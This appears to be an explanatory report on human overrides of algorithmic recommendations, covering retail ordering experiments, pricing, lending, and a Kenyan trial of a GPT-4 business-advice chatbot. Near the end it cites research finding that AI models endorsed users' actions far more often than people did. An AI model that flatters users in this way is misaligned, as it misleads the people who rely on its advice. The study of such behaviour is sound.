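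Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need the interruption most.

Giving a first answer does not protect people completely. In the car-price experiment, everyone judged the car before seeing the AI's answer, yet participants abandoned a correct judgement about once on average. No group saw the AI's answer straight away, so we cannot tell whether judging first made this less common. Non-experts also have little reason to stand by a first answer that is only a guess, as when a new manager guesses 20 lunches and then sees a recommendation of 28.

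A person's own first answer may be more useful for showing them where to look. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents in which reviewers finish their own assessment before seeing the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences and gives extracts from the document as evidence for each of the AI's judgements. Reviewers can check those extracts without repeating the whole evaluation. The paper does not test whether people make better decisions with the tool.

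Starting without AI may also affect how people feel about the result. In an experiment at the clothing company H&M, employees who began developing ideas before using AI felt a stronger sense of ownership over them (Nordqvist, 2026, *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership*). The researchers measured employees' willingness to promote the ideas, not whether the ideas succeeded. A store manager who feels ownership of an order might defend it more readily whether it is good or bad.

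The most obvious drawback of asking for a first estimate is the time it takes. If each estimate takes 10 seconds, asking for one on each of 300 lines adds 50 minutes to the day, compared with two and a half minutes for 15 lines.

### Warnings

A notice that AI can make mistakes takes almost no time to read, but it applies equally to every recommendation on the screen, so it doesn't help the manager tell the bad ones from the good ones.

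A more specific warning is more likely to work. Matschak and colleagues suggest telling users when an explanation may be imprecise "in cases like this", though they did not test this. Even a specific message helps only readers who can use it. For instance, a description of an AI's reliability influenced the West Point cadets but hardly affected the public.

With chatbots, the reminder could go to the AI instead of the person. In Okumura's tests, a one-sentence request restored most of the caution about causal claims. A software company could add that request automatically, so the shop owner would not have to know to ask.

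### An order screen, redesigned

A convenience store's order screen might list 300 lines with every quantity already filled in. A "Why?" button opens a paragraph of AI-written reasons. A banner warns that AI can make mistakes, and one button confirms the whole order.

On the new screen, about 285 lines keep their pre-filled quantities, because past forecasts for those items have been close to actual sales. The other 15, including Friday's boxed lunches, move to the top and have empty boxes. Beside the box for the lunches, the screen shows that the shop sold 26, 31, 22 and 24 on the last four Fridays, and that it ran out at 12:40 on the most recent one. The software's suggestion of 28 appears only after the manager types 24. It comes with a range of 22 to 34 that has covered sales on eight out of ten similar days. A note below it reads, "Assumes a normal Friday. Do you know of anything different?"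 The manager can accept 28, keep 24 or change the number with a single tap.

| Change to the screen | Result behind it | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Leave only uncertain lines to the manager | People beat the AI only when its confidence was low (Agarwal and colleagues) | Members of the public judging facts online |
| Flag those lines at the top | Flags improved later moves too, but helped novices less (INSEAD Knowledge) | Chess |
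| Ask for the manager's number first | Early tests reduced automation bias, but three later interventions failed (*AI Watchdog*) | One-off decision tasks and psychiatric risk |
| Replace the paragraph with sales figures and sell-out times | Rationales swayed people most on matters of judgement (Lane and colleagues) | Screening competition entries |
| Show these facts without a "Why?" button | Only about 45% chose to see an explanation (Harvard Business School AI Institute) | Simulated loan decisions |
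| State the forecast's assumption and ask about local events | People undervalued an explanation that complemented what they knew (Chan) | Simulated loan decisions |
| Show a range based on past errors | People who saw a probability caught more mistakes, though the result was not quite significant (SmarterArticles) | Visual puzzles |
| Make a change as easy as an acceptance | People corrected fewer errors when it took more work (Beck and colleagues) | Checking emissions figures |
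| Replace the general banner with notes on particular lines | A description of the AI's reliability influenced cadets but not the public (Kahn and colleagues) | Identifying aircraft |

None of the results in the table come from shops. There is some evidence from shops for showing staff the sell-out time, because staff at the European supermarkets made harmful cuts after stockouts. But the researchers didn't test whether showing staff that time would prevent the cuts.

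At 30 seconds each, the 15 uncertain lines on the new screen add seven and a half minutes. If ordering used to take an hour and the software has cut that by 36.5%, as in the Chinese chain, the manager would still finish in about 46 minutes. If that is too long, the request for a first number is probably the part to drop, because the evidence for it is mixed and it is the most likely to annoy people. A chain could also keep the request in a random half of its stores and compare waste and stockouts between the two groups after a few months.

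## When staff may overrule the system: field experiments in retail and finance

Several companies have run trials comparing results when staff can overrule a tool with results when they can't. Laboratory experiments mostly count right answers, but a trial in a working firm can also measure profit, sales and defaults. These measures may give a quite different picture, because some mistakes cost far more than others. A shop that orders the wrong amount of ten slow-selling items may lose less than one that orders the wrong number of boxed lunches for Friday.

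Company records alone can mislead, because staff choose what to override. Suppose managers mostly raise orders for products that are becoming popular. Those products will sell well anyway, so comparing them with the products managers left alone makes the overrides look better than they are. An experimenter can avoid this problem by letting staff make their changes as usual and then carrying out only a random selection of them. Apart from chance, any later difference in profit between products whose changes were carried out and those whose changes were not must come from the changes.

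### Two experiments with car parts

*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) describes a 12-month field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, covering more than 30,000 products. The retailer's tool forecasts demand for each product in each store, using data such as local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and flags weak products for removal. The company's professional buyers, called merchants, rejected more than half of these removals. The company randomly chose the stores where it would follow the merchants' rejections and ignored them in the others.

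Merchants' overrides of the tool reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020). They reduced profitability for mature and declining products, which were most of the retailer's products, but raised it by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which are new to the market. The tool had little sales history for these new products, while merchants could ask their suppliers about demand. Suppliers hear about demand for a new car part before ordinary shops do, because dealers handle repairs while a car is under warranty and buy their parts from the manufacturers.

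*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports the opposite overall result from an experiment at a spare-parts chain. This time merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. Their changes raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation.

It is tempting to conclude that staff should supply information and leave the decision to the software. But the experiments differed in several ways:

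| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The decision to remove a product | The demand forecast |
| Number of products | Over 30,000 | 17,476 |
| What the researchers compared | Stores that followed or ignored the overrides | Products with or without merchants' changes |
| How often merchants made changes | For more than half of the flagged products | For about 80% of established products |
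| Profitability compared with the tool alone | −5.77% | +4.92% |

Both experiments probably took place at the same retailer. Each was run at an American car-parts chain, and George Mason University reported in 2021 that Kesavan and Kushwaha were working with the first retailer on further experiments. The published summaries don't name the company, so this is a guess. Even if the retailer was the same, the tool and the merchants could have changed between the two experiments.

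Merchants in the 2020 experiment also had a narrower choice than people adjusting a forecast, who can raise or lower it. The merchants could only keep a product that the tool recommended removing, so every mistaken override left an unwanted part on the shelf. If merchants are simply reluctant to drop products, this design would test their judgement where it is weakest.

So we can't attribute the whole swing of more than ten percentage points to where the merchants' input entered, though there is still good reason to think the entry point matters. A stocking decision combines a prediction of how many units will sell with a calculation of what it costs to hold too many or too few. Merchants may know more about likely sales, but software is better at the calculation. In the convenience store, a manager who knows about an event next door could enter how many lunches customers will probably want,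 and the software would weigh the waste against the lost sales.

Laboratory evidence supports this division of work. Flicker (2025) developed a method that takes a manager's forecast, corrects it for bias and turns it into a range of likely demand. In eight experiments, the method outperformed both the managers' own orders and the comparison algorithms, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of recent research in *Management Science*.

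### Which forecast changes paid

In the 2025 experiment with 24 merchants, the tenth of products that had earned the most gross margin in the previous year accounted for about two thirds of the net gain from the merchants' changes, and the top fifth accounted for 97%. The changes reduced profit on some low-margin products. The company could therefore have kept nearly all of the benefit by asking merchants to review only the top fifth, or about 146 products each instead of 728.

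Higher margins presumably give merchants more reason to take care. Kesavan and colleagues also looked at whether merchants had an opportunity to improve on the tool, as with new products, and whether they had the ability, for which the researchers used the size of the supplier. The results for forecast accuracy show how much the opportunity matters:

| Average squared forecast error | Tool alone | With merchants' changes |
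|---|---|---|
| Growth-stage products | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established products | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High-margin products | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low-margin products | 2.18 | 2.69 |

(Lower is better. The differences for established and low-margin products could be due to chance.)

A manager with useful information can still make a forecast worse by overreacting to it. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 40 lunches and the shop sells 30. A manager who cuts the forecast by 15 ends up 5 away instead of 10. One who cuts it by 25 ends up 15 away, which is worse than the original even though the cut was in the right direction. A change in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice the forecast's error.

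The web appendix to the 2025 paper extends this to many forecasts at once. Leaving aside any consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low:

change in forecast variance = variance of the adjustments + 2 × covariance of the adjustments with the tool's errors

Variance measures how widely the errors or adjustments spread, and covariance measures whether the two move together. The first term is never negative, so adjustments always add some noise. They help only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it, meaning that people mostly lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. For the merchants, the sum was 2,361 − 2 × 2,065, or about −1,768. On average, when a merchant moved a forecast by one unit, it needed to move about 0.87 units in that direction (2,065 ÷ 2,361), which is above the break-even figure of 0.5.

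Merchants' changes raised profit more when the product came from a large supplier, yet forecasts for those products did not become significantly more accurate. One possible reason is that an average gives errors on all parts equal weight, while a retailer gains much more from fixing an error on a profitable part. A chain that judged its merchants by forecast accuracy alone could therefore stop them from making useful changes.

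### Two cuts per machine

Another approach is to limit how often staff can override the system. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* with 553 workers at a Chinese retailer. The retailer has more than 59,000 smart vending machines and stocks about 4,000 products, and software decides how much of each product to put in each machine. The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of three rules: no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine.

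| Compared with no overrides | Inventory | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two cuts per machine | −1.28% | No harm |

Unlimited overrides probably cost the company more than they saved. For a machine that sells 10,000 yuan of goods a month at a 30% margin and holds 5,000 yuan of stock, losing 1.19% of sales would cost about 36 yuan a month in margin, and stock would fall by about 98 yuan. The company would break even only if each yuan of stock removed saved it 0.37 yuan a month in spoilage, financing and handling. That is possible for fresh food but unlikely for bottled water. Workers with limited overrides cut stock by about two thirds as much, without the loss of sales.

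The limit works by making workers choose. Suppose that a worker is inclined to cut five products in one machine, and that a right cut saves 4 yuan while a wrong one loses 6 yuan:

| Product | Chance that the cut is right | Expected gain (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 3.0 |
| B | 80% | 2.0 |
| C | 60% | 0.0 |
| D | 45% | −1.5 |
| E | 30% | −3.0 |

Without a limit, the worker makes all five cuts and gains 0.5 yuan. With a limit of two, a worker who knows which cuts are safest makes only A and B and gains 5 yuan. Zhao and colleagues call this selective filtering. They confirmed it by estimating the effect of overrides on the products that workers changed, which showed that workers under the limit picked better products to override.

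The example also shows that a limit helps less when workers can't tell which cuts are worth making. A worker who picks two of the five cuts at random gains only 0.2 yuan on average. This may be why experienced workers benefited most from the limit. The gains were also larger for growth-stage products, as in the car-parts experiments, and for products that gave workers a stronger incentive.

New staff may gain more from good suggestions than from the right to overrule them. Zhang and Narayandas (2025) randomly gave some customer service agents at a meal delivery platform AI-written suggestions for their chats with customers. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that the suggestions helped the less experienced agents most.

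A fixed limit will sometimes block good changes. If an office building closes for a week, its vending machine needs less of nearly every product. Zhao and colleagues also simulated a policy that adapts the limit to the situation. It raised the probability of a sale by 9.1% in the simulation, but they have not tested it on real machines. A simpler solution would be to let workers report the closure once, so that the software can adjust all the quantities.

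### Software that blocks overrides

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, instead used software to select which overrides to block. Its pricing algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace it with a larger one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these changes affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

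The software scored each proposed change by comparing the predicted profit margins at the manager's price and the algorithm's price. The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only changes with poor scores. Blocking a random selection of these changes raised profits, and the gains were larger for changes with worse scores.

In the second experiment, with about 650,000 products in eight countries, Zalando blocked all changes to randomly selected products, whatever the changes' scores. Revenue fell and profit did not change significantly. These averages combined good and bad overrides, which had very different effects. The managers' changes with good scores had raised profit. Blocking those with poor scores again seemed to help, but this time the result could be due to chance.

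It is a little surprising that this worked, because the score comes from the software's own predictions and so should undervalue any change based on a fashion trend that has not yet reached the data. But many poor changes may have had nothing to do with information that only the managers had. Category managers always set the same discount in every country, which saves them time but ignores differences in demand, and software can detect that kind of mistake without information about fashion trends.

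This method may suit inexperienced staff better than a fixed limit, because they do not need to know which of their changes are best. But it would need an exception for changes based on real news, such as one that a store manager has marked "event next door".

Another human review might not have caught the poor discounts. Zalando's pricing managers already approve the category managers' changes, but in batches that can contain thousands of products, and they check only whether the overall discount fits the country's business targets.

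### Loans and reasons that don't fit

In lending, staff may be able to spot a tool's mistakes from the reasons it gives. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had human evaluators assess loan applications with an algorithm's help, varying how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. In all four combinations, the evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues did not find this synergy on average in experiments with generative AI.

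The algorithm was already highly accurate, so agreeing with it was usually right. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the improvement came from a fairly small number of corrections. Seeing the algorithm's reasons helped evaluators choose better when to disagree, without making them disagree much more often.

Inconsistency, or what Lu calls "self-contradiction", helped the evaluators. For example, a tool might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing six years of steady income and no missed payments among its main reasons. An evaluator can see that something is wrong without repeating the whole credit assessment. In the laboratory experiments, too, explanations seemed to help most when people could check them easily.

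The main benefit was that evaluators rejected fewer people who would have repaid. They did not approve significantly more people who later defaulted. Lu gives no sample size or error rates in the interview, so it is hard to judge how many borrowers this would affect at a typical lender. Lu also does not explain how the researchers found out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

Evaluators made decisions worse when they overrode the algorithm too often. Suppose an algorithm gets 900 of 1,000 applications right. If evaluators make 40 overrides and 30 are correct, the total rises to 920. If they make 200 and 60 are correct, they catch twice as many mistakes, but the total falls to 820. A bank that counted only the mistakes its staff caught would prefer the second group.

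In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang describe a separate field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and an explanation from the machine. This is consistent with the idea that explanations help by exposing inconsistencies, because an evaluator who knows little about the applicant has little to compare the explanation with.

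Algorithms can still improve loan assessment. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and algorithmic assessment of car loans in a randomised experiment. The algorithmic process brought 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage must have come from the riskier and more complicated ones, which many banks would instinctively send to a person.

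### A banker's final say

A company may also keep a person involved because customers prefer it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. The researchers built a machine learning model to advise on these investments. Bankers saw the model's advice and decided what to recommend. They changed the advice considerably, but its average quality did not fall.

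The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first decision and judged how risky the loans were. Then they received one of three kinds of advice, at random, and made a final decision:

- the AI's advice
- the advice from the banker and the AI together
- the same joint advice, but with a label that presented it as the banker's alone

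Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier loans. In this experiment, following the advice more closely also left them better off. However, the bankers had changed some of the recommendations, so the AI group and the joint group did not see exactly the same advice, and the banker's involvement may not explain all of the difference.

Customers who thought the advice came from a banker alone followed it about as closely as those who knew about the AI, so they were probably not reasoning that a banker and an AI make a better team. An additional online experiment suggests that a person's involvement made the advice seem more trustworthy but not more accurate.

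The bankers' involvement does not seem to have improved the advice itself, but it helped because customers acted on good advice that they would otherwise have ignored. Customers' trust would do harm if the advice were bad, so a bank that advertises human review should make sure that its bankers check the advice rather than just approve it.

### Private information, incentives and accuracy

Overrides worked best where staff were likely to have information that the tool lacked. This was clearest for growth-stage products, which stood out in both car-parts experiments and the vending experiment. By contrast, the savings bank's staff had no obvious source of extra information about the loans, and their changes did not noticeably improve the advice.

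People are poor at judging when their own information is worth using. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports online experiments in which participants predicted demand for products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's using much the same weights every time, so they departed from the algorithm too little when they knew something valuable and too much when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced their prediction error by 25%. The redesigned order screen's note that the forecast assumes a normal Friday serves much the same purpose.

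Incentives also matter, but a sales bonus may not be enough to get staff to follow an algorithm's advice. In an experiment in Japan, an algorithm recommended which drinks to put in vending machines. Workers had an incentive to increase sales but were unwilling to follow the recommendations, mainly because doing so meant extra work (HKUST, 2022). Simulations had suggested that the algorithm would raise revenue, but revenue did not rise in the field experiment (HKUST, 2023). If following a tool's advice takes extra effort, such as moving heavy crates, a company has to make the job easier or pay for the effort.

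Staff may also overrule the system to serve somebody else's interests. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes records from a car-parts retailer. These suggest that managers cut recommended stock too often because they wanted to please independent store owners worried about cash.

In a field experiment at a pharmaceutical company, Krakowski and colleagues (2025) adapted procedures, authority, training and incentives to salespeople's ways of thinking. The salespeople did better with AI when the company made these changes, and could do worse than before when it didn't.

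The accuracy of the tool is the hardest of the three points to compare, because it means something different for a price, a forecast and a loan. But for yes-or-no decisions with equally costly mistakes, it is possible to work out how strong a person's reason for an override has to be. An override is worth making only if the tool is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. So the warning sign has to be more common among the tool's wrong recommendations than among its right ones, by a factor of at least:

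tool's accuracy / (1 − tool's accuracy)

If a tool is right 75% of the time, the odds that it is right are 3 to 1. At 90% accuracy they are 9 to 1, and at 98% they are 49 to 1. A loan officer's vague feeling that an applicant seems reliable might justify overruling the weakest of these tools, but hardly the strongest. A phone call confirming that the tool has confused the applicant with someone else would justify overruling any of them.

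## Chatbot advice to small-business owners: a field experiment in Kenya

Small-business owners who consult a chatbot have to come up with their own questions, which may be about anything, whereas ordering software and credit scores each address one fixed question. The charity GiveDirectly offered a ChatGPT-powered chatbot to 832 people in rural Rwanda who were receiving cash grants. It expected questions about the programme, spending plans and basic business. According to GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, people soon asked about family conflicts too.

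The advice is also open-ended. A store manager gets one number to accept or change, while a business owner may get five suggestions that all sound sensible. Usually no area manager reviews the owner's choice. The choice may take months to affect profits, and by then a new competitor or a drought may have affected them too. Because there is no single recommendation to judge as right or wrong, researchers can't easily count correct and wrong overrides. They can still test whether owners with a chatbot earn more than owners without one.

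### An adviser on WhatsApp

Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran this test with 640 owners in Kenya (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). They recruited the owners from May 2023 through Facebook adverts that did not mention AI. The businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits mostly ranged from about $15 to $340.

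The researchers randomly gave 322 of the owners free, unlimited access to a WhatsApp assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4. They instructed it to learn about the business and then give three to five practical, inexpensive suggestions in simple English. The suggestions were numbered, so an owner could type "3" to hear more about the third. The researchers warned these owners that the advice might be wrong, and encouraged them to describe their situation in detail and think carefully about which suggestions to use.

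The other 318 owners received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. These served as a placebo, since they were supposed to help but earlier research had found that people rarely use such guides.

The researchers surveyed all owners three times before introducing the assistant and four times in the two months or so afterwards. Each time, they asked for revenue and profit over the last 7 and 30 days and combined the four figures into one index. 97% of owners completed all four follow-up surveys.

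### No average effect, but a large gap

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses were below the median before the experiment with those above it, and these two groups moved in opposite directions. In the final version, published in the journal *Management Science* as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while the stronger ones may have gained over 15%. The gap was more than 0.20 standard deviations. The 2024 version has slightly different estimates, but it gives their margins of error:

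| | Effect of the assistant (standard deviations) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All owners | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Weaker businesses | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger businesses | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Gap between the two | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

A gain of 15% would be about as large as that from good human-taught training programmes, which typically cost hundreds of dollars per person, while the assistant cost a few dollars. But a charity that looked only at the average would have concluded that the assistant was harmless, even though it was probably causing half of its users to lose money.

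### From the questions to the choices

In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues concluded that owners of weaker businesses did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. By August they had dropped this explanation. Both groups sent the assistant a similar number of messages on similar topics. The researchers also trained a model to predict from an owner's messages whether the business was weak or strong. It was right 49.2% of the time, which is worse than always picking the larger group (51.8%).

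The advice did not differ between the groups either. A model trained on the assistant's answers did equally badly, and the median owner in each group received 15 suggestions.

The weaker owners also did not follow the advice more closely than the stronger ones. In the published paper's online appendix, Otis and colleagues compare the words in the assistant's answers with the words owners later used to describe changes to their businesses. Both groups picked up words from the advice, the stronger owners slightly more.

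Stronger and weaker owners put different suggestions into practice. With the assistant, the share of weaker owners who mentioned discounts or advertising rose from 41% to about 53%. Stronger owners more often described changes specific to their business, and used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones". *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, a 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review article by the same researchers, gives examples of such changes, including an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

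Discounts are easy to introduce but can be expensive. Suppose a shop buys a product for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. A 10% discount cuts the profit on each sale from 20 shillings to 10, so the shop has to sell twice as many to make the same profit.

This can explain how the same list of suggestions helps one owner and harms another. For example, five suggestions might change profit by +12%, +4%, 0%, −6% and −10%. If the effects add up, an owner who picks the best two gains 16%, one who picks the worst two loses 16%, and one who picks two at random gains nothing on average.

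The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The researchers arrived at the explanation by exploring the text after their planned survey measures, such as management practices and innovation, showed no clear pattern. Their search for discounts and advertising was also crude, because it counted any description containing "free", "offer" or "reduc" and so would include an owner who wrote about reducing debts.

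Among owners without the assistant, about 55% of the stronger ones mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of the weaker ones. The assistant raised the weaker owners' rate to roughly that of the stronger ones. So discounts and adverts can't be bad for every business. Perhaps the weaker owners used them where they didn't fit, or carried them out badly. The experiment didn't randomise which suggestions people followed, so it can't show whether either explanation is right.

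### Yoghurt and a special meal

One of the two full conversations in the appendix is with a milk seller from the weaker group, who had raised prices after a supplier did and was losing customers. The seller asked how to make customers understand the increase. The assistant answered that question but did not ask how many customers had left or whether the higher price was still worth charging.

The seller later asked what else to sell. The assistant suggested tea and coffee, cereal, bread, sweeteners and other dairy products. The seller chose dairy, perhaps because it seemed closest to the existing business. The assistant then recommended asking customers what they wanted and starting with a small quantity. It also mentioned that dairy products need proper storage. The seller asked for more detail only about finding suppliers.

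The yoghurt failed, and some time later the seller reported that they had no reliable supplier and that customers didn't like the new products. When the seller asked for more ideas, the chatbot's first suggestion was to make cheese, which the seller had already named as one of the products causing trouble.

The other conversation is with the owner of a fast-food business beside a minibus terminus, who was in the stronger group and faced a lot of competition. One of the assistant's suggestions was a distinctive menu. The owner objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that customers on low incomes might not pay for them. The assistant then suggested ways to make the idea cheaper, such as using local ingredients and serving smaller portions.

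The owner said they would discuss the suggestions with their team, and later reported that one new special meal had brought in fair returns. They asked about replacing the whole menu only after this result. The assistant recommended adding one dish at a time and collecting feedback. The owner pointed out that many customers were travellers, whose opinions might reveal little about everyday trade, and the assistant suggested asking regulars instead.

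These are only two conversations, and the appendix doesn't give either owner's profits. The milk seller may have been unlucky, or may have tested the yoghurt in small quantities without saying so. Still, the fast-food owner told the assistant why its advice might not work, and the milk seller's messages show no similar feedback. This feedback improved the next round of suggestions, so the owner's judgement affected the quality of the advice as well as the choice among suggestions.

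### How firm the result is

The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones. After a correction for testing several results at once, the p-values are 0.02 for the loss, 0.09 for the gain and 0.02 for the gap between them. Converted to percentages, the 2024 margins of error run from a 13% loss to a 3% loss for weaker businesses, and from a 2% loss to a 30% gain for stronger ones.

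The result also depends somewhat on the scale. It is weaker on two registered versions of the index that use a log-like scale, which is closer to measuring percentage changes. Otis and colleagues reject this scale because businesses reporting zero revenue or profit distort it. Their objection is reasonable, but it means the main result is based on changes in shillings.

Owners reported their own revenue and profit, and nobody checked their accounts. Memory errors would make the estimates less precise without favouring either group. If owners had wanted to please the researchers, those with the assistant would presumably have reported gains, so a wish to please can't easily explain the losses. Two months is also a short time. A discount can lose money at first and bring in regular customers later, so early figures could make it look worse than it was.

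It is unclear how new the owners were to AI because the reported figures contradict each other. The researchers' 2026 article reports that 80% had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool, but the appendix reports that 36% had been using ChatGPT at least once a week before the experiment. Frequent users' results were not clearly different from the others', so the weaker owners' problem doesn't seem to have been a lack of experience with chatbots.

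GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and the models of 2026 are far more capable. A better model might give fewer harmful suggestions, which would make a poor choice less damaging. It might also prompt the owner for prices and costs before recommending a discount. But the owner would still have to mention that most of the stall's customers are passing through.

### Trials with newer models

Several trials should show whether the Kenyan result holds for newer models, but those that measure profits have not yet produced results. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) is a registered trial with 332 owners in and around Kampala, half of whom received a customised AI mentor from November 2025 to November 2026. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) is a trial of digital business tools with 600 informal firms. The firms that get the tools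 also see industry benchmarks, which are meant to reduce overconfidence. The final survey is due in 2027.

Research on employees has mostly found the opposite of the Kenya result. J-PAL's *AI for social good* concludes from early evidence that AI tools within businesses help less skilled workers more. The results probably differ because a customer service agent can send a suggested reply almost unchanged, while a business owner has to decide whether a suggestion suits the business.

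Other studies test ways to help people use open-ended AI, but none shows that these help owners choose more profitable advice. *Business Model Design Support System Using Generative AI* (Watanabe and Uchihira, 2025) tested a system with guided prompts and a database of real business models. Beginners benefited most, while experts could manage with an ordinary chatbot. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) showed some of 515 fast-growing start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, and these start-ups found 44% more uses for it than the others. This suggests examples from similar firms help people see more options, but the weaker Kenyan owners already had plenty.

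A small project in Maryland addresses the problem of judging advice more directly. In *Evaluating Beyond the Screen*, Zhao, Pineda and colleagues (2026) had 14 workshop attendees check AI-written business plans, first alone, then in pairs and then as a group. The software linked each claim in a plan to what the owner had typed, which made invented products and wrong prices easier to find. Reviewing plans together gives owners the colleagues they usually lack. However, the approach works best for checking facts, and a group of beginners may find a bad discount as appealing as one beginner does.

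### Choosing as a skill

If the researchers' explanation is right, an owner needs some business judgement to benefit from business advice, and the people who most want an adviser may be the least able to use one. But an owner with good judgement may still have a weak business because of a poor location or too little money to carry out a good idea. Otis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether better choices alone would have prevented the losses.

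Warning owners to be careful is evidently not enough, since everyone with the assistant had received that warning. Asking the chatbot to choose is also risky. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 studies, describes research in which 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. An owner who asks why a discount will work is likely to get a list of reasons. Competitors may also be getting the same advice, and if every stall at the terminus cuts its prices, none gains an advantage.

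The researchers' 2026 article recommends decision checklists, warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins, and a person to consult about important decisions. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that some evidence supports adding human coaches. Training is another possibility, and *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) registers a trial of a short online course that teaches owners about generative AI and basic business practices such as marketing and stock management.

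A useful checklist could be short. Before suggesting a discount, the assistant could ask for the product's price and cost, then show how many more the shop would need to sell to make the same profit. If an owner sells 30 a week of the product that costs 80 shillings and sells for 100, a 10% discount would mean selling 60 a week to make the same profit. The owner could then try the discount on that one product for two weeks. If sales rose only to 40 a week, the trial would cost 400 shillings in lost profit (2 × (30 × 20 − 40 × 10)), and the owner would know not to cut prices across the whole shop.

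## What company records and long observation show about overrides

Many companies could study overrides without running an experiment, because their software already stores what it recommended and what staff did. These records can cover thousands of decisions under ordinary working conditions, and researchers who observe a company for years can see habits that a short trial would miss. But staff choose which cases to override, and the records lack the random selection that solved this problem in the retail field experiments. Researchers must therefore estimate what would have happened if staff had followed the tool, and the estimate depends on the method they use.

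### A lender that brought people back

A lender in Zhejiang, China, has tried three ways of approving loans to small businesses. Loan officers made the decisions until 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. But a legal cap on interest rates kept the lender from charging risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, so the AI rejected too many applicants for the business to grow. The company then hired new loan officers to make the final decisions with the AI's advice.

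In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied 18,490 loans that these officers approved in 2024. The AI uses over 20,000 variables to recommend approval or denial, and it proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term even when it recommends denial. The officer reads its report, spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and can then change any of the AI's recommendations.

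Officers were more generous than the AI. On average, they approved loans of 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest for about 25 months, while the AI had proposed 126,947 yuan at 18.2% for about 17 months. The AI had recommended denying 61% of the loans they approved. The data leave out every application the officers rejected, so the 61% figure is not the share of the AI's denials that they overruled. The figure is also weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because the company brought the officers in to approve more loans.

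To find out whether the officers' changes paid off, the researchers calculated the profit on each loan twice:

profit = present value of what the borrower pays back − amount lent

officer's contribution = (actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount actually lent

In their example, the AI proposed a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the lender made a profit of 5,933 yuan. Since the AI's limit was half as high, the researchers assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid it on the same schedule. At the AI's interest rate, the lender would then have made 3,491 yuan. The officer therefore added 2,442 yuan of profit, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

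By this measure, officers added value on 52% of loans. The median contribution was close to zero (0.02%), but the mean was about −0.5%, because the worst decisions lost far more than the best ones gained. A larger loan brings in some extra interest if the borrower repays, but can lose much of the extra principal if the borrower defaults.

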